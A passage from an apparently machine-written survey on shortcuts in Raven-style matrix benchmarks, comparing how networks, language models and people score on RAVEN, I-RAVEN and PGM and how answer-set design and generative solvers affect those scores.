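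A large fall in score is stronger evidence of an answer-set shortcut than a small one. ResNet-18's 13-point fall is weak evidence because two research groups got RAVEN scores almost 24 points apart with that network. A 45-point fall is much harder to explain by differences in training, especially for CoPINet, which also scores above 90% on RAVEN with the matrix hidden.

A high RAVEN score alone is not evidence of shortcut use. CoPINet scored 91.4% and SCL 91.6%, although only CoPINet could compare candidates. Rel-Base scored 91.7%, and it probably did not use the shortcut, because it processes the nine panels of a completed matrix. The survey gives no I-RAVEN score for Rel-Base. Interpreting a RAVEN score requires knowing how the network handles the candidates or testing it on other answer sets.

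### The claim that CoPINet surpassed people

Zhang and colleagues reported that CoPINet had surpassed human performance on RAVEN, with 91.4% against 84.4%. They called the competition "inherently unfair", because the people had nothing like the network's training. They didn't know that the answer sets gave it a second advantage. The scores by layout make that advantage visible:

| Layout | People, RAVEN | CoPINet, RAVEN | CoPINet, I-RAVEN |
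|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.5% | 95.1% | 54.4% |
| 2×2 grid | 81.8% | 77.5% | 36.8% |
| 3×3 grid | 79.6% | 78.9% | 31.9% |
| Side by side | 86.4% | 99.1% | 51.9% |
| One above the other | 81.8% | 99.7% | 52.5% |
| Small object inside large | 86.4% | 98.5% | 52.2% |
| 2×2 grid inside large object | 81.8% | 91.4% | 42.8% |

CoPINet's lead comes entirely from the four layouts with two components. A second component gives someone who works out the rules more to do, and people scored lower on these layouts than on single objects. But it also makes the problem easier to solve with the shortcut, because a single object has three attributes that can change, while two objects have six. RAVEN's program can therefore spread its seven changes more widely, which makes the correct panel stand out more. On I-RAVEN, without that advantage, CoPINet did best on single objects, as people had on RAVEN.

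Zhang and colleagues took the high scores on two-component layouts as a sign that the contrasting mechanism was efficient. They were also struck by how little training data CoPINet needed. Trained on 658 RAVEN problems, it scored 44.5%, close to its later score on I-RAVEN after training on 42,000. On PGM it needed 300,000 problems to reach 43.9%. A simple pattern in RAVEN's answer sets can explain such fast learning, whereas the rules can't, because I-RAVEN uses the same ones.

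CoPINet's 46.1% on I-RAVEN is well above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight answers. If errors on the three attributes are independent, a network with that score picks correctly between an attribute's two values about 77% of the time, since 0.77³ is about 0.46. CoPINet therefore learned something about the rules when it couldn't use the answer-set shortcut, but far too little to support a claim of superhuman reasoning.

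SCL, which appeared in 2020, is a better candidate for that claim. Its 91.6% on RAVEN is also above the human score of 84.4%, and it can't use the shortcut. Comparing these two scores is fairer than using SCL's 95.0% on I-RAVEN, because the people solved RAVEN problems and would probably have found I-RAVEN easier too. The objection about training still applies. The human scores are also imprecise, since each layout's score is consistent with 44 answers, and if there were only that many, most of the scores have a standard error of about six points.

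### Training on one answer set and testing on another

A more direct test is to train a network on RAVEN and then, without changing its weights, test it on I-RAVEN. Since the matrices are of the same kind, whatever the network has learned about the rules still applies, and only the shortcut stops working. Sahu and colleagues did this with DCNet, SRAN and SAViR-T, using every pairing of the three datasets. The table combines their results with scores for networks trained and tested on the same dataset, some of which come from other research groups:

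| Network | Trained on | Tested on RAVEN | Tested on I-RAVEN | Tested on RAVEN-FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCNet | RAVEN | 93.6% | 14.7% | 27.4% |
| DCNet | I-RAVEN | 37.9% | 49.4% | 51.7% |
| DCNet | RAVEN-FAIR | 57.8% | 46.5% | 54.5% |
| SRAN | RAVEN | 56.1% | 72.8% | 78.5% |
| SRAN | I-RAVEN | 57.1% | 60.8% | 71.9% |
| SRAN | RAVEN-FAIR | 54.7% | 60.5% | – |
| SAViR-T | RAVEN | 94.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
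| SAViR-T | I-RAVEN | 95.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| SAViR-T | RAVEN-FAIR | 94.7% | 88.3% | 97.4% |

After training on RAVEN, DCNet and SAViR-T had almost the same RAVEN score. On I-RAVEN, without retraining, SAViR-T rose to 97.0% and DCNet fell to 14.7%, barely above chance. This is the clearest evidence that two networks can reach the same RAVEN score in different ways. A copy of DCNet retrained on I-RAVEN scored 49.4%, which understates how heavily the RAVEN-trained copy relied on the shortcut. DCNet's design could learn something about the rules, but training on RAVEN did little to encourage this because the shortcut already gave the right answer to nearly every training problem.

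DCNet's 27.4% on RAVEN-FAIR is also consistent with it using the shortcut. Picking the most central candidate doesn't help on I-RAVEN but helps somewhat on RAVEN-FAIR, so a network that does this should score higher on RAVEN-FAIR than on I-RAVEN, though far lower than on RAVEN.

SRAN's results isolate the effect of easier distractors, because the network had no shortcut to lose. With the same weights, the copy trained on RAVEN scored almost 17 points higher on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN. Its 72.8% on I-RAVEN was also 12 points above the 60.8% scored by the copy trained on I-RAVEN itself. That second comparison is doubtful, however, because the 60.8% comes from SRAN's designers and the 72.8% from Sahu and colleagues, who may have trained the network better.

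Results from the copies trained on RAVEN-FAIR suggest that its remaining leak also affects networks that are given the matrix. After this training, SRAN scored lower on RAVEN than on I-RAVEN, as expected from RAVEN's harder distractors. DCNet scored 11 points higher on RAVEN, perhaps because it had learned from RAVEN-FAIR to favour central candidates. SAViR-T also scored higher on RAVEN, by six points, which is harder to explain because it scores candidates separately.

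This test also has a weakness, because a network that scores candidates jointly might have learned the rules and still choose wrong answers when the answer sets are of an unfamiliar kind. The reverse test gives some idea of the size of this effect. When Sahu and colleagues trained DCNet on I-RAVEN and tested it on RAVEN, it scored 37.9%, about 11 points below its I-RAVEN score, and harder distractors could account for much of that drop. So an unfamiliar answer set alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 79 points.

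An answer set in which the shortcut points to a wrong panel would test more directly whether a network relies on the shortcut. In the worked example, an experimenter could start from the square of size 4 and shade 9, which is wrong, and make seven copies that each differ from it in one attribute. One copy would have shade 6 and be the correct answer. A network that picks the panel most like the others would choose the original square almost every time and score close to zero, while one that applies the colour rule would choose correctly. Because the colour rule alone is enough to solve this problem, the test would not show whether a network had learned all three rules.

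## Whether models infer the rule when the answer set is balanced

SAViR-T scored 98.1% on I-RAVEN, where comparing the candidates with one another doesn't help. Its score therefore can't come from that shortcut, but it could come from others. To infer a rule, a solver has to work out from the first two rows which rule holds and then apply it to the third. A network might instead find the answer from the third row alone, or rely on patterns that hold only for the combinations of rules, attributes and values in its training problems. I-RAVEN's training and test problems come from the same program, so a network that relies on such patterns could also score highly.

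### Solving the third row on its own

The third row of the worked example has a pentagon of size 2 and shade 6, then a triangle of size 3 and shade 6. In the I-RAVEN answer set shown earlier, every candidate is a square or a triangle, has size 4 or 2, and has shade 6 or 9. A pentagon followed by two triangles fits none of RAVEN's four rules, and neither do sizes 2, 3, 2 or shades 6, 6, 9. A solver that knows the four rules can therefore pick the square of size 4 and shade 6 by checking which values fit some rule, without looking at the first two rows or inferring which rule governs the matrix.

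This shortcut doesn't work on every problem. If the program had used size 5 instead of size 2 as the wrong value, the solver would have needed the other rows, because 2, 3, 5 fits an arithmetic rule. Still, the context-blind test can't detect the shortcut, because it hides the third row.

Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, measured a shortcut of this kind in a related puzzle. The three panels in the top row show one of four relations (progression, XOR, OR or AND) in an attribute such as the number of shapes. The bottom row has two panels, and the solver picks a third from four candidates so that the same relation holds there, often in a different attribute, such as line colour.

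In what Hill and colleagues call normal training, the wrong candidates have random values of the bottom row's attribute. When they trained a network on these problems with the top row hidden, it reached 97% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The network probably picked the one candidate that completed a relation, since random values rarely complete any.

To fix this, they made every wrong candidate complete the bottom row with a relation other than the one in the top row. All four candidates then fit some relation, and only the top row shows which one is right. With these contrasting candidates, the network that wasn't given the top row scored 32%.

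The choice of wrong candidates also changed what networks learned when they saw the whole problem. In the table, all the test problems have contrasting candidates:

| What is new in the test problems | Trained with random candidates | Trained with contrasting candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing of top-row and bottom-row attributes | 58% | 83% |
| Attribute in the bottom row | about 60% | about 80% |
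| Values between the familiar ones | 45% | 93% |
| Values above the familiar ones | 43% | 62% (trained with both kinds) |

The comparison favours the second group, because its training candidates resembled those in the test. Hill and colleagues therefore also tested new pairings of attributes on an equal mix of both kinds of problem. Training on contrasting candidates still helped all four architectures, raising accuracy from 72% to 95% for WReN and from 77% to 82% for a ResNet-50.

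Making contrasting candidates by hand requires knowing the relations in advance. Hill and colleagues tested two alternatives in a version of the task that used lists of numbers instead of drawings. Generating many random candidates and training only on those the network scored highest gave 77% accuracy on new pairings. Training a second network to propose confusing candidates gave 62%. Hand-made contrasting candidates gave 89%, and random ones gave 25%, the level of guessing.

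I-RAVEN's program balances the two values of each attribute, but it doesn't require the wrong value to complete the third row under another rule. An experimenter could find out how much this matters by training a network on I-RAVEN with the first two rows hidden.

### Leaving rules out of training

*A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Li, 2025) tests whether a model can solve I-RAVEN matrices that use a rule missing from its training problems. One version of the training set had no problems in which any attribute followed a progression. A second version also left out every problem with an arithmetic rule, so only the constant and distribute-three rules remained.

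Li trained three models on each version. CoPINet and DCNet received the drawings. The third was a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which Li trained from scratch on text. Each panel became a short code for the position, type, size, colour and angle of its objects, and the transformer wrote the code for the missing panel. Li then tested each model both on rules it had trained on and on the omitted ones:

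| Model | One rule omitted: familiar rules | One rule omitted: omitted rule | Two rules omitted: familiar rules | Two rules omitted: omitted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 92.6% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| CoPINet | 58.5% | 30.3% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| DCNet | 56.9% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 23.9% |

All three models did much worse on the omitted rules. The gap was even wider in the single-object layout, where the transformer solved every problem with familiar rules but only 45.3% of those with the omitted one. It still got 96.9% of the individual symbols right on those problems. Li explains that candidates often differ by only one or two symbols, so one mistake is enough to make the model select the wrong panel. The code for a single centred object also includes its position, which never changes, so some symbols are trivial to predict.

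How poor a result 47% is depends on which other rules the test problems contained. On I-RAVEN, a solver that applies two of the three rules it needs and guesses the third is right half the time. If Li's test problems combined a progression with familiar rules, the transformer may have learned nothing about progressions. But Li describes the test data as containing only the omitted rule. If every attribute followed a progression, 47% would be well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, and the transformer would have applied something it learned in training. It may have solved some progressions because they also fit a familiar rule, as 1, 2, 3 fits arithmetic (1 + 2 = 3).

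Part of the drop may also come from progressions being harder than the other rules. Li doesn't report how a model trained on all four rules scores on progressions alone, which would show how much of the drop comes from omitting the rule. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though, since the transformer went from perfect accuracy to less than half in the simplest layout.

CoPINet and DCNet scored higher on familiar rules when Li removed two rules rather than one. Li suggests that the networks had less to learn. A high score on familiar rules is therefore weak evidence of how well a network would handle a wider range of them.

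### Familiar rules on new attributes

Li's models had no chance to learn the omitted rule. *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* sets an easier task, in which models see every rule and attribute in training and only the combination of the two is new at test. In the colour regime, colour stays constant along the rows of every training matrix, while size and type can follow any rule. In the test matrices, colour follows one of the other three rules. Similar regimes cover size, type, position and pairs of attributes. The answer sets come from I-RAVEN's balanced procedure.

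Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, added a new network, PoNG, which processes the panels of each row as a group. The table compares it with SCL, which had the highest average of the thirteen earlier networks, and with a hypothetical solver that applies all the familiar rules perfectly and guesses on the held-out attributes:

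| Test problems | SCL | PoNG | Solver that guesses on held-out attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN, nothing held out | 83.4% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Colour | 65.1% | 80.3% | about 57% |
| Size | 65.6% | 73.5% | about 57% |
| Type | 49.5% | 59.4% | about 57% |
| Colour and size | 40.8% | 44.7% | about 31% |
| Colour and type | 32.0% | 34.3% | about 31% |
| Size and type | 33.5% | 32.1% | about 31% |

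The last column is a calculation. In the single-object layout, a held-out attribute always varies in the answer set, so the solver scores 50% with one held-out attribute and 25% with two. In layouts with more attributes, the program may pick three familiar ones, and then the solver doesn't have to guess. The averages of 57% and 31% over the seven layouts assume that the program is equally likely to pick each available attribute, counting number and position as one.

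PoNG's 80.3% on colour is far above 57%, so it probably applied rules to colour that it had learned on other attributes. Its 59.4% on type is barely above the guessing solver's score, and neither network did much better than that solver on the two pairs that include type. The networks may have transferred slightly more than these scores suggest, because training on constant types could teach a network to expect the same shape again, which would make it do worse than guessing. Even so, they didn't learn rules they could apply to every attribute, despite balanced answer sets and high accuracy on I-RAVEN.

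The regime for position is harder than the scores of PoNG (79.3%) and SCL (76.7%) suggest, because position can change only in the three layouts with grids. If PoNG had solved every problem in the other four layouts, it would have solved only about 52% of the grid problems.

People also find unfamiliar combinations hard. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, tested people on a simpler task with one example row and two choice rows, only one of which follows the example's rule. Both choices follow some rule, so a solver can't succeed just by finding an orderly row. The researchers trained networks to recognise 35 of 40 rules and then tested them on the other five. Each network picked the choice row whose internal representation was closer to the example's.

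SCL chose wrongly in 26.8% of trials and people in 27.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rules that were hard for people also tended to be hard for SCL. The 25 people were recruited online and had no training on any of the rules, while SCL had seen many examples of the other 35. The result shows that a network can represent a new combination well enough to match it with another example, but not that it can use the combination to complete a matrix.

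### New values in PGM

In PGM's extrapolation regime, the test problems use the upper half of the shades and sizes, after training on the lower half. The table adds later networks to the blind ResNet and WReN:

| Network | Neutral | Interpolation | Held-out triple pairs | Held-out triples | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind ResNet | 22.4% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| WReN (2018) | 62.6% | 64.4% | 41.9% | 19.0% | 17.2% |
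| MLRN (2020) | 98.0% | 57.8% | – | – | 14.9% |
| STSN (2023) | 98.2% | 78.5% | – | – | 20.4% |
| Slot Abstractor (2024) | 91.5% | 91.6% | 78.3% | 20.4% | 39.3% |
| DRNet (2024) | 99.1% | 83.8% | 78.1% | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| PoNG (2025) | 98.1% | 75.2% | 97.7% | 46.1% | 19.9% |

MLRN, which applies one relation network to the output of another, is the clearest case of a high score that doesn't generalize. It beat WReN by 35 points in the neutral regime but scored below WReN in extrapolation, where it was less than one point above a blind network, one that isn't given the matrix. Blind networks score far below MLRN's 98.0% in the neutral regime, so MLRN must have used the matrix and not just PGM's answer-set leak. But what it learned depended on the shades and sizes in its training problems. Mondal and colleagues also trained it on I-RAVEN, where it reached only 29.8%.

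A network could fail at extrapolation because it represents the new values poorly, even if it has learned the rule. STSN's result makes this explanation less likely. STSN divides each panel into slots, each ideally describing one object, and a transformer then scores each candidate together with the context. In the extrapolation regime, Mondal and colleagues also used panels from the neutral regime to train the part that produces the slots, so its training covered the full range of shades and sizes. Only the transformer's training was restricted to the lower half of that range. STSN still scored just 20.4%.

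Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, kept the slots and changed the reasoning part. Their network compares the features of each pair of objects and passes on only the strength of the match and information about position, so a match between two dark shapes can look the same as a match between two pale ones. This raised extrapolation accuracy to 39.3%, almost twice STSN's score, although the network did worse than STSN in the neutral regime. They note that 39.3% is still well below what one would expect of people. They tested the network on PGM but not on I-RAVEN.

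STSN can learn to solve I-RAVEN, but it doesn't do so reliably. Its 95.7% score is the best of five training runs, which used settings chosen for the network and added randomly altered copies of the images. In *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, three runs with a standard setup averaged 59.0%, with a standard deviation of 18.5 points.

The newest networks have made progress on some kinds of generalisation. PoNG scored 97.7% on held-out triple pairs, which shows that it can combine familiar rules in ways absent from its training data. The scores of almost 50% on held-out triples are harder to interpret because, as Shang and colleagues point out, those test problems still mix familiar and unfamiliar rules. Rules about the colour of shapes remain the hardest to learn without examples. In Małkiński and Mańdziuk's comparison of seven recent networks, none scored above 16.9% in the regime that holds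 out these rules.

*DIO* (2025) reports 99.6% accuracy in the neutral regime, which leaves almost no room for improvement. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) still describes the gap between fitting the training distribution and systematic generalisation as a central problem of the field.

### Models that never trained on matrices

General-purpose language and vision-language models usually take these tests without training on the dataset, so they don't have 42,000 labelled answer sets from which to learn how a generator works. *TopoPerception* (2025) distinguishes shortcuts that depend on statistical patterns across a dataset from those visible in a single problem. A model tested without training can exploit mainly the second kind.

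A solver can find the candidate that most resembles the others from a single RAVEN answer set, but without training on RAVEN it needs some other reason to treat that candidate as correct. A language model might tend to choose the most typical option, or it might have learned the strategy from general advice about multiple-choice tests. Its training data could also include discussions of RAVEN's flaw, which researchers have written about since 2020.

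Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) offer indirect evidence in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*. They turned RAVEN's single-object problems into text and gave them to language models with and without the eight candidate answers. GPT-4 scored 69.7% with the candidates and 41.0% when it had to describe the missing panel itself. In a version that used numbers instead of words, it scored 53.5% with the candidates and 33.0% without them.

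If GPT-4 solved the same problems in both conditions and the candidates helped only with the rest, it was right on 49% of the remaining problems in the word version and 31% in the number version. A solver that knows two of the three rules and guesses among the remaining candidates in a RAVEN answer set would be right 25% to 33% of the time. Partial knowledge of the rules could therefore explain the result in the number version. In the word version, GPT-4 may also have used the shortcut, or it may sometimes have known the answer but described it in a form that the scoring didn't accept. Repeating the test with I-RAVEN's candidates would help to separate these two explanations.

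Newer models do much better on visual puzzles. *VRIQ* (2026) tested models on five kinds of abstract puzzle, including matrices. Seventeen models below the frontier averaged 26.8%, which *VRIQ* describes as near chance, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.3% at medium reasoning effort and 70.9% at high effort. The models saw complete puzzles, so these results don't show how well a model could score from the answer candidates alone.

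### Tests with the question or image withheld

Researchers have tested current models with part of the problem hidden, but on other kinds of benchmark. *MMGist* (2026) gave five models questions about images but withheld the images. The models still correctly answered 51.2% of the expert-level questions in the MMMU benchmark. *MMGist* attributes such success to wording that gives the answer away and to knowledge the models already have.

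*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with ten choices per question, when both the image and the question were hidden. That is about five times chance.

Less drastic changes give similar results. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) blurred images, removed parts of them or reduced the visual information that reached the model, and found that benchmark scores often fell less than expected. Coarse visual cues may be enough to answer some of those questions, so a small drop doesn't always mean the model ignored the image.

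A model can also keep its score without the image by repeating one answer, if that answer is common in the benchmark. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from questions about three-dimensional scenes and traced many of the scores that persisted to models that gave the same answer repeatedly.

The meaning of a choices-only score for a particular question also depends on how the model reached its answer. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, uses three language models that answer without seeing the question. Models scored much higher on full questions that they could also answer from the choices alone. Yet accuracy was slightly lower on questions the toolkit flagged as having shortcuts than on others. Some questions may be easy with or without their text, so the higher scores don't prove that the models used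 a shortcut.

Balepur and colleagues likewise conclude that a model's accuracy when it sees only the choices isn't enough to show that the dataset or the model is flawed, and they recommend reading the model's written reasoning as well. In one flawed question, a single option differed in kind from the others. After the researchers rewrote the choices to be alike, the models could no longer find the answer without the question. I-RAVEN's balanced answer sets use much the same approach with drawings.

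None of these withholding studies used matrix problems, where world knowledge is little help, so their figures don't transfer. There is no direct evidence on whether a current model would pick the most typical candidate. A simple test would be to show a model the eight candidates from each RAVEN or I-RAVEN problem, with no matrix and no marked examples, and ask which is correct. A score well above chance (12.5%) on RAVEN but not on I-RAVEN would mean that the model had found the shortcut without training.

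## Producing the answer instead of choosing it

A solver that has to produce the missing panel can't use an answer-set shortcut, because there is no answer set. It is also harder to rely on the third row alone. In the worked example, that row begins with a pentagon and a triangle, so a square, a hexagon or a circle would each complete a set of three shapes. Only the first two rows show that the answer is a square. A random guess among the 300 possible single-object panels would be right one time in 300, instead of one in eight. Psychologists have built tests for people that work this way, and a few machine-learning groups have built systems that generate the missing panel.

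### How people use the candidates

People mainly solve matrix problems in two ways. In constructive matching, they work out the rules, picture the missing panel and then look for it among the candidates. In response elimination, they go through the candidates and discard those that don't seem to fit. *A Log File Analysis on the Validity of Partial Solutions* (Weber, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) cites broad evidence that constructive matching is associated with higher scores and makes the scores a better measure of general intelligence.

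Researchers infer the strategy from what people report, how long they look at the matrix and how often their eyes move between the matrix and the candidates. Forthmann, Förster and colleagues (2020), in *How Much g Is in the Distractor?*, note that people may use both strategies on one problem, turning to elimination when they can't construct an answer. Elimination could therefore be partly a result of finding a problem hard, not only a cause of low scores. But strategy also seems to affect scores in its own right. Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023), in *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, cite evidence that someone with a smaller working memory who constructs answers can outscore someone with a larger one who eliminates candidates.

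They also describe a strategy called counting, in which the test-taker picks the candidate whose features are most common among the options, as networks learned to do on RAVEN. In the figures they collect, this kind of shortcut finds the answer without the matrix in about half the problems of Raven's advanced test and in 35% to 75% of the problems in four newer tests. The fault is therefore common, but RAVEN was an extreme case because counting works on almost every problem in it.

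### Better distractors

Pallentin and colleagues designed the HeiQ test to prevent counting. For problems with three rules, it uses the same cube of eight candidates as I-RAVEN. Each distractor has a different combination of right and wrong features, so the distractor a person picks shows which rules they applied correctly.

Among 72 people who took both tests, HeiQ scores correlated with final school grades at 0.49, compared with 0.38 for Raven's advanced test. The reported *p*-value for the difference, 0.048, is from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.095, so the evidence for HeiQ's advantage is suggestive at best.

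Distractors can also help diagnose mistakes. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* (Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues, 2026) presents a free program that makes four kinds of distractor, based on the errors people make in Raven's tests. A distractor may repeat a panel next to the empty cell, look unlike anything in the matrix, follow a rule that the matrix doesn't use, or be the correct panel with one feature changed.

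They argue that distractors should resemble the correct answer, so that only people who apply the rules can find it. The same reasoning supports RAVEN's seven distractors, each of which is the correct panel with one change. An answer set made mostly of such distractors would leak the answer in the same way, although a mixture of the four kinds should leak less.

A designer could also add a "none of the above" option and leave the correct panel out of some problems, so that someone who had eliminated all but one candidate would still have to check the last one. But this wouldn't have removed the shortcut from RAVEN. In the worked example, taking the correct panel out of the RAVEN answer set would still leave square, size 4 and shade 6 as the most common values among the seven distractors. A solver who noticed that no candidate combined them could choose "none of the above" without seeing the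 matrix.

### Tests in which people build the answer

In the Design a Matrix test (DESIGMA), people build the missing panel by clicking on symbols, so they have no candidates to eliminate. The 24 symbols form six groups of four, and each rule governs one group. Each symbol can be included or left out, which gives almost 17 million possible answers, so a random guess is very unlikely to be right.

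*Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* (Koch, Spinath and colleagues, 2022) presents a free alternative to DESIGMA, which is a commercial product. It has 220 problems, each answered by selecting from 20 elements. Koch and colleagues tested it online on 2,561 applicants to German medical schools, who each received 28 problems. On average, applicants solved about 17 of the 28, and 25 applicants solved them all. Koch and colleagues cite evidence that building the answer makes matrix tests more valid, but that evidence comes from DESIGMA. They had no data yet on how scores on their own problems relate to other tests or to later achievement.

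A constructed answer also shows how much of a problem someone solved. Weber and colleagues gave 198 students 18 DESIGMA problems containing 48 rules in total. The students solved 38% of the problems but 63% of the rules. The two scores correlated at 0.94, so scoring by rule changed little overall, but it distinguished more finely between people who solved few whole problems. In another sample of 169 people, scoring by rule also predicted school grades better than scoring whole problems did, especially at lower ability.

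Scoring by rule would be useful for machines too, because overall accuracy on I-RAVEN doesn't show which rules a network has learned.

Click records give some evidence of how people reach their answers. In *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing*, Weber, Koch and colleagues (2025) divided the time spent on DESIGMA problems into time before the first rule, time between rules and time spent clicking within a rule. They propose that people use the pauses between rules to plan how to solve the next one. People with shorter pauses tended to click faster, jump back and forth between rules less, and score higher. Together, the three times explained 24.3% of the variation in scores beyond what total time explained.

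This fits the idea that people who do well work through the rules one by one, but it isn't independent confirmation of the 2023 results. The two samples match in size, average age and share of women, so they are probably the same 198 people. The timings also can't prove that people spend the pauses planning.

### A network that draws the ninth panel

Pekar and colleagues trained a network to draw the missing panel of PGM problems. The part that draws the answer receives only the eight context panels, because otherwise it could learn to copy the correct candidate. It works in four steps:

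1. It encodes the first two rows and the first two columns and measures how the rows differ from each other, and likewise the columns.
2. It combines the result with the two visible panels of the last row and of the last column.
3. It converts this into 64 numbers that describe an image, with some random variation.
4. A decoder draws a panel from the 64 numbers.

The random variation is there because a PGM problem can have many correct answers. Training encourages variation in only half of the 64 numbers, and which half can differ from problem to problem. The aim is to let noise attributes vary while the attributes that follow a rule stay fixed.

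Training does use the candidates. The decoder learns to draw by reconstructing them from compressed versions. Training also makes the third row and column, when completed with the generated panel, similar to those completed with the correct candidate and dissimilar to those completed with the seven distractors.

The network learns from the distractors which differences matter. When Pekar and colleagues left them out of this comparison, one measure of accuracy fell from 65.4% to 52.7%. A leak in the answer sets could in principle affect what the network learns from the distractors, for example by teaching it to draw unusually full panels. But the network still couldn't find the answer to a new problem by comparing candidates.

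### Who judges the drawing

The distractors come back in the scoring as well. Pekar and colleagues replaced the correct candidate with the generated panel and asked three trained recognition networks to solve the problem. They counted the generated panel as right if the network chose it over the seven distractors. The table shows how often each network did so, and how often it chose other panels put in the same place:

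| Panel shown with the seven distractors | WReN | LEN | MRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 76.9% | 79.6% | 93.3% |
| Real answer, redrawn by the decoder | 62.9% | 66.2% | 80.6% |
| Generated answer | 58.7% | 60.1% | 65.4% |
| Random image from the decoder | 22.3% | 29.6% | 21.5% |

Redrawing the real answer lowers its score by about 13 points, so part of the gap between real and generated answers comes from the quality of the drawing. Generated answers score only 4 to 6 points below redrawn ones with WReN and LEN, but 15 points below them with MRNet. MRNet is the most accurate of the three networks and may have detected errors that the other two missed.

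The random images in the last row have nothing to do with the matrix, yet the networks chose them about twice as often as expected by chance. A network's choice is therefore weak evidence that a particular drawing obeys the rules. Even a perfect judge would have to choose one of the panels, and could choose a wrong one because it breaks fewer rules than the distractors do.

Pekar and colleagues also ran two studies with people. In one, three extensively trained participants each attempted 30 problems with the redrawn real answer and 30 with the generated one. They scored 72.2% with the real answers and 63.3% with the generated ones. With only 90 responses of each kind, a difference of nine points could easily be due to chance.

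The other study needed no training or distractors. Its 22 participants compared the generated panel with the real answer on the attribute governed by the rule. They judged 70.1% of the generated panels correct, against 6.4% of randomly chosen candidates. This is the best evidence that the network usually draws a correct answer, because the result doesn't depend on how hard the distractors are or on a network's judgement. However, it covers only 140 comparisons of each kind.

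### Training without candidates

RAISE, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains without candidate answers. It learns by hiding panels anywhere in a complete matrix and predicting them from the rest. It converts each visible panel into eight short lists of numbers, called latent concepts. Ideally, each describes one attribute, such as size, though some may be redundant. For each concept, RAISE uses the rows and columns to select one of four learned rules, then applies that rule to fill in the missing value. A decoder draws the panel from the completed concepts.

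To learn the rules, RAISE relies partly on labels that give the kind of rule each attribute follows. These labels cover 5% of the training problems in four of RAVEN's seven layouts, 20% in the layout with a grid inside a large object, and 100% in the two plain grid layouts. Without any labels, average accuracy on RAVEN falls from 90.0% to 54.5%.

To get these scores, Shi and colleagues had RAISE predict the ninth panel and then pick the candidate closest to the prediction. On I-RAVEN, the same trained system scored 92.1%. RAISE can't have learned either dataset's answer-set shortcut, because its training included no answer sets. The small rise fits the explanation that I-RAVEN's distractors are easier to rule out.

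Picking the candidate closest to the generated image can count a wrong image as correct. Suppose RAISE generated a square of size 4 and shade 7 for the worked example, where the correct shade is 6. The I-RAVEN answer set contains only shades 6 and 9, so the closest candidate would be the correct one and RAISE would be scored as right. RAVEN's answer set also includes shade 8, which is as close to 7 as the correct shade is.

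The score also depends on how closeness is measured. When RAISE compares pixels instead of latent concepts, its score on RAVEN drops from 90.0% to 72.9%, although its predictions are the same. Two triangles in one corner of a panel share few pixels with two triangles in another corner, even when position is a noise attribute and both panels are correct.

Shi and colleagues also tested RAISE on panels missing from positions other than the ninth. RAVEN has no candidates for those positions, so they used panels from other problems as distractors. With seven of these, RAISE chose correctly in 97.0% of problems with a 3×3 grid, compared with 77.7% when it chose among RAVEN's own candidates for the ninth panel. The gap is probably due more to panels from unrelated problems being easy to rule out than to other positions being easier to predict. Easy distractors can therefore raise a system's score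 even if it never trained on distractors.

In the same study, the network of Pekar and colleagues scored 12.0% on RAVEN when it picked the candidate closest in pixels to its drawing, 13.8% when it compared internal representations, and 32.7% when it chose by its panel scores. These results look very poor next to its performance on PGM, but Shi and colleagues had to adapt the program to RAVEN's rule labels, and the scoring differed. On RAVEN-FAIR, Pekar and colleagues reported that MRNet chose their generated panels 60.7% of the time. Generation scores can therefore depend heavily on the training and the scoring method.

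### Computing the missing attributes

The algebraic method of Xu and colleagues trains only its object detectors, not its reasoning part. The detectors first read the position, type, size and colour of every object. The program then writes each object as a product of symbols, such as "left × square × black × large", and uses algebra to find what the panels in a row have in common. It looks for four kinds of pattern, which correspond to RAVEN's four kinds of rule.

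To produce an answer, the program keeps the patterns that the first two rows share and applies them to the third. In the worked example, this gives the square of size 4 and shade 6. The first row's sizes (1, 2 and 3) fit both a sum and a progression, but the second row's sizes (3, 4 and 5) don't fit a sum, so the program discards the sum. If the shared patterns leave several possible values for an attribute, or none, the program picks a value at random.

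The method selected the right candidate in 93.2% of I-RAVEN problems, but its generated answers had an average similarity of only 67.7% to the real ones. Unlike accuracy, this similarity gives credit for partial matches. Xu and colleagues compute it by pairing the objects that occupy the same position in the generated and the real panel. Each pair's score is the share of its four attributes that match. They add up these scores and divide by the number of positions occupied in either panel.

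This measure can give a wrong answer a high score and a correct answer zero. In the single-object layout, a panel that is wrong only in size scores 75%, and one that is wrong in type, size and colour still scores 25% because its position matches. In the earlier problem where any two pentagons of the right size are correct, the benchmark's answer might have them in the top two cells of a 2×2 grid. If the program put the same pentagons in the bottom two cells, no positions would match and the similarity would be zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that random attributes in the grid layouts may be one reason for the low average.

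### When many panels are correct

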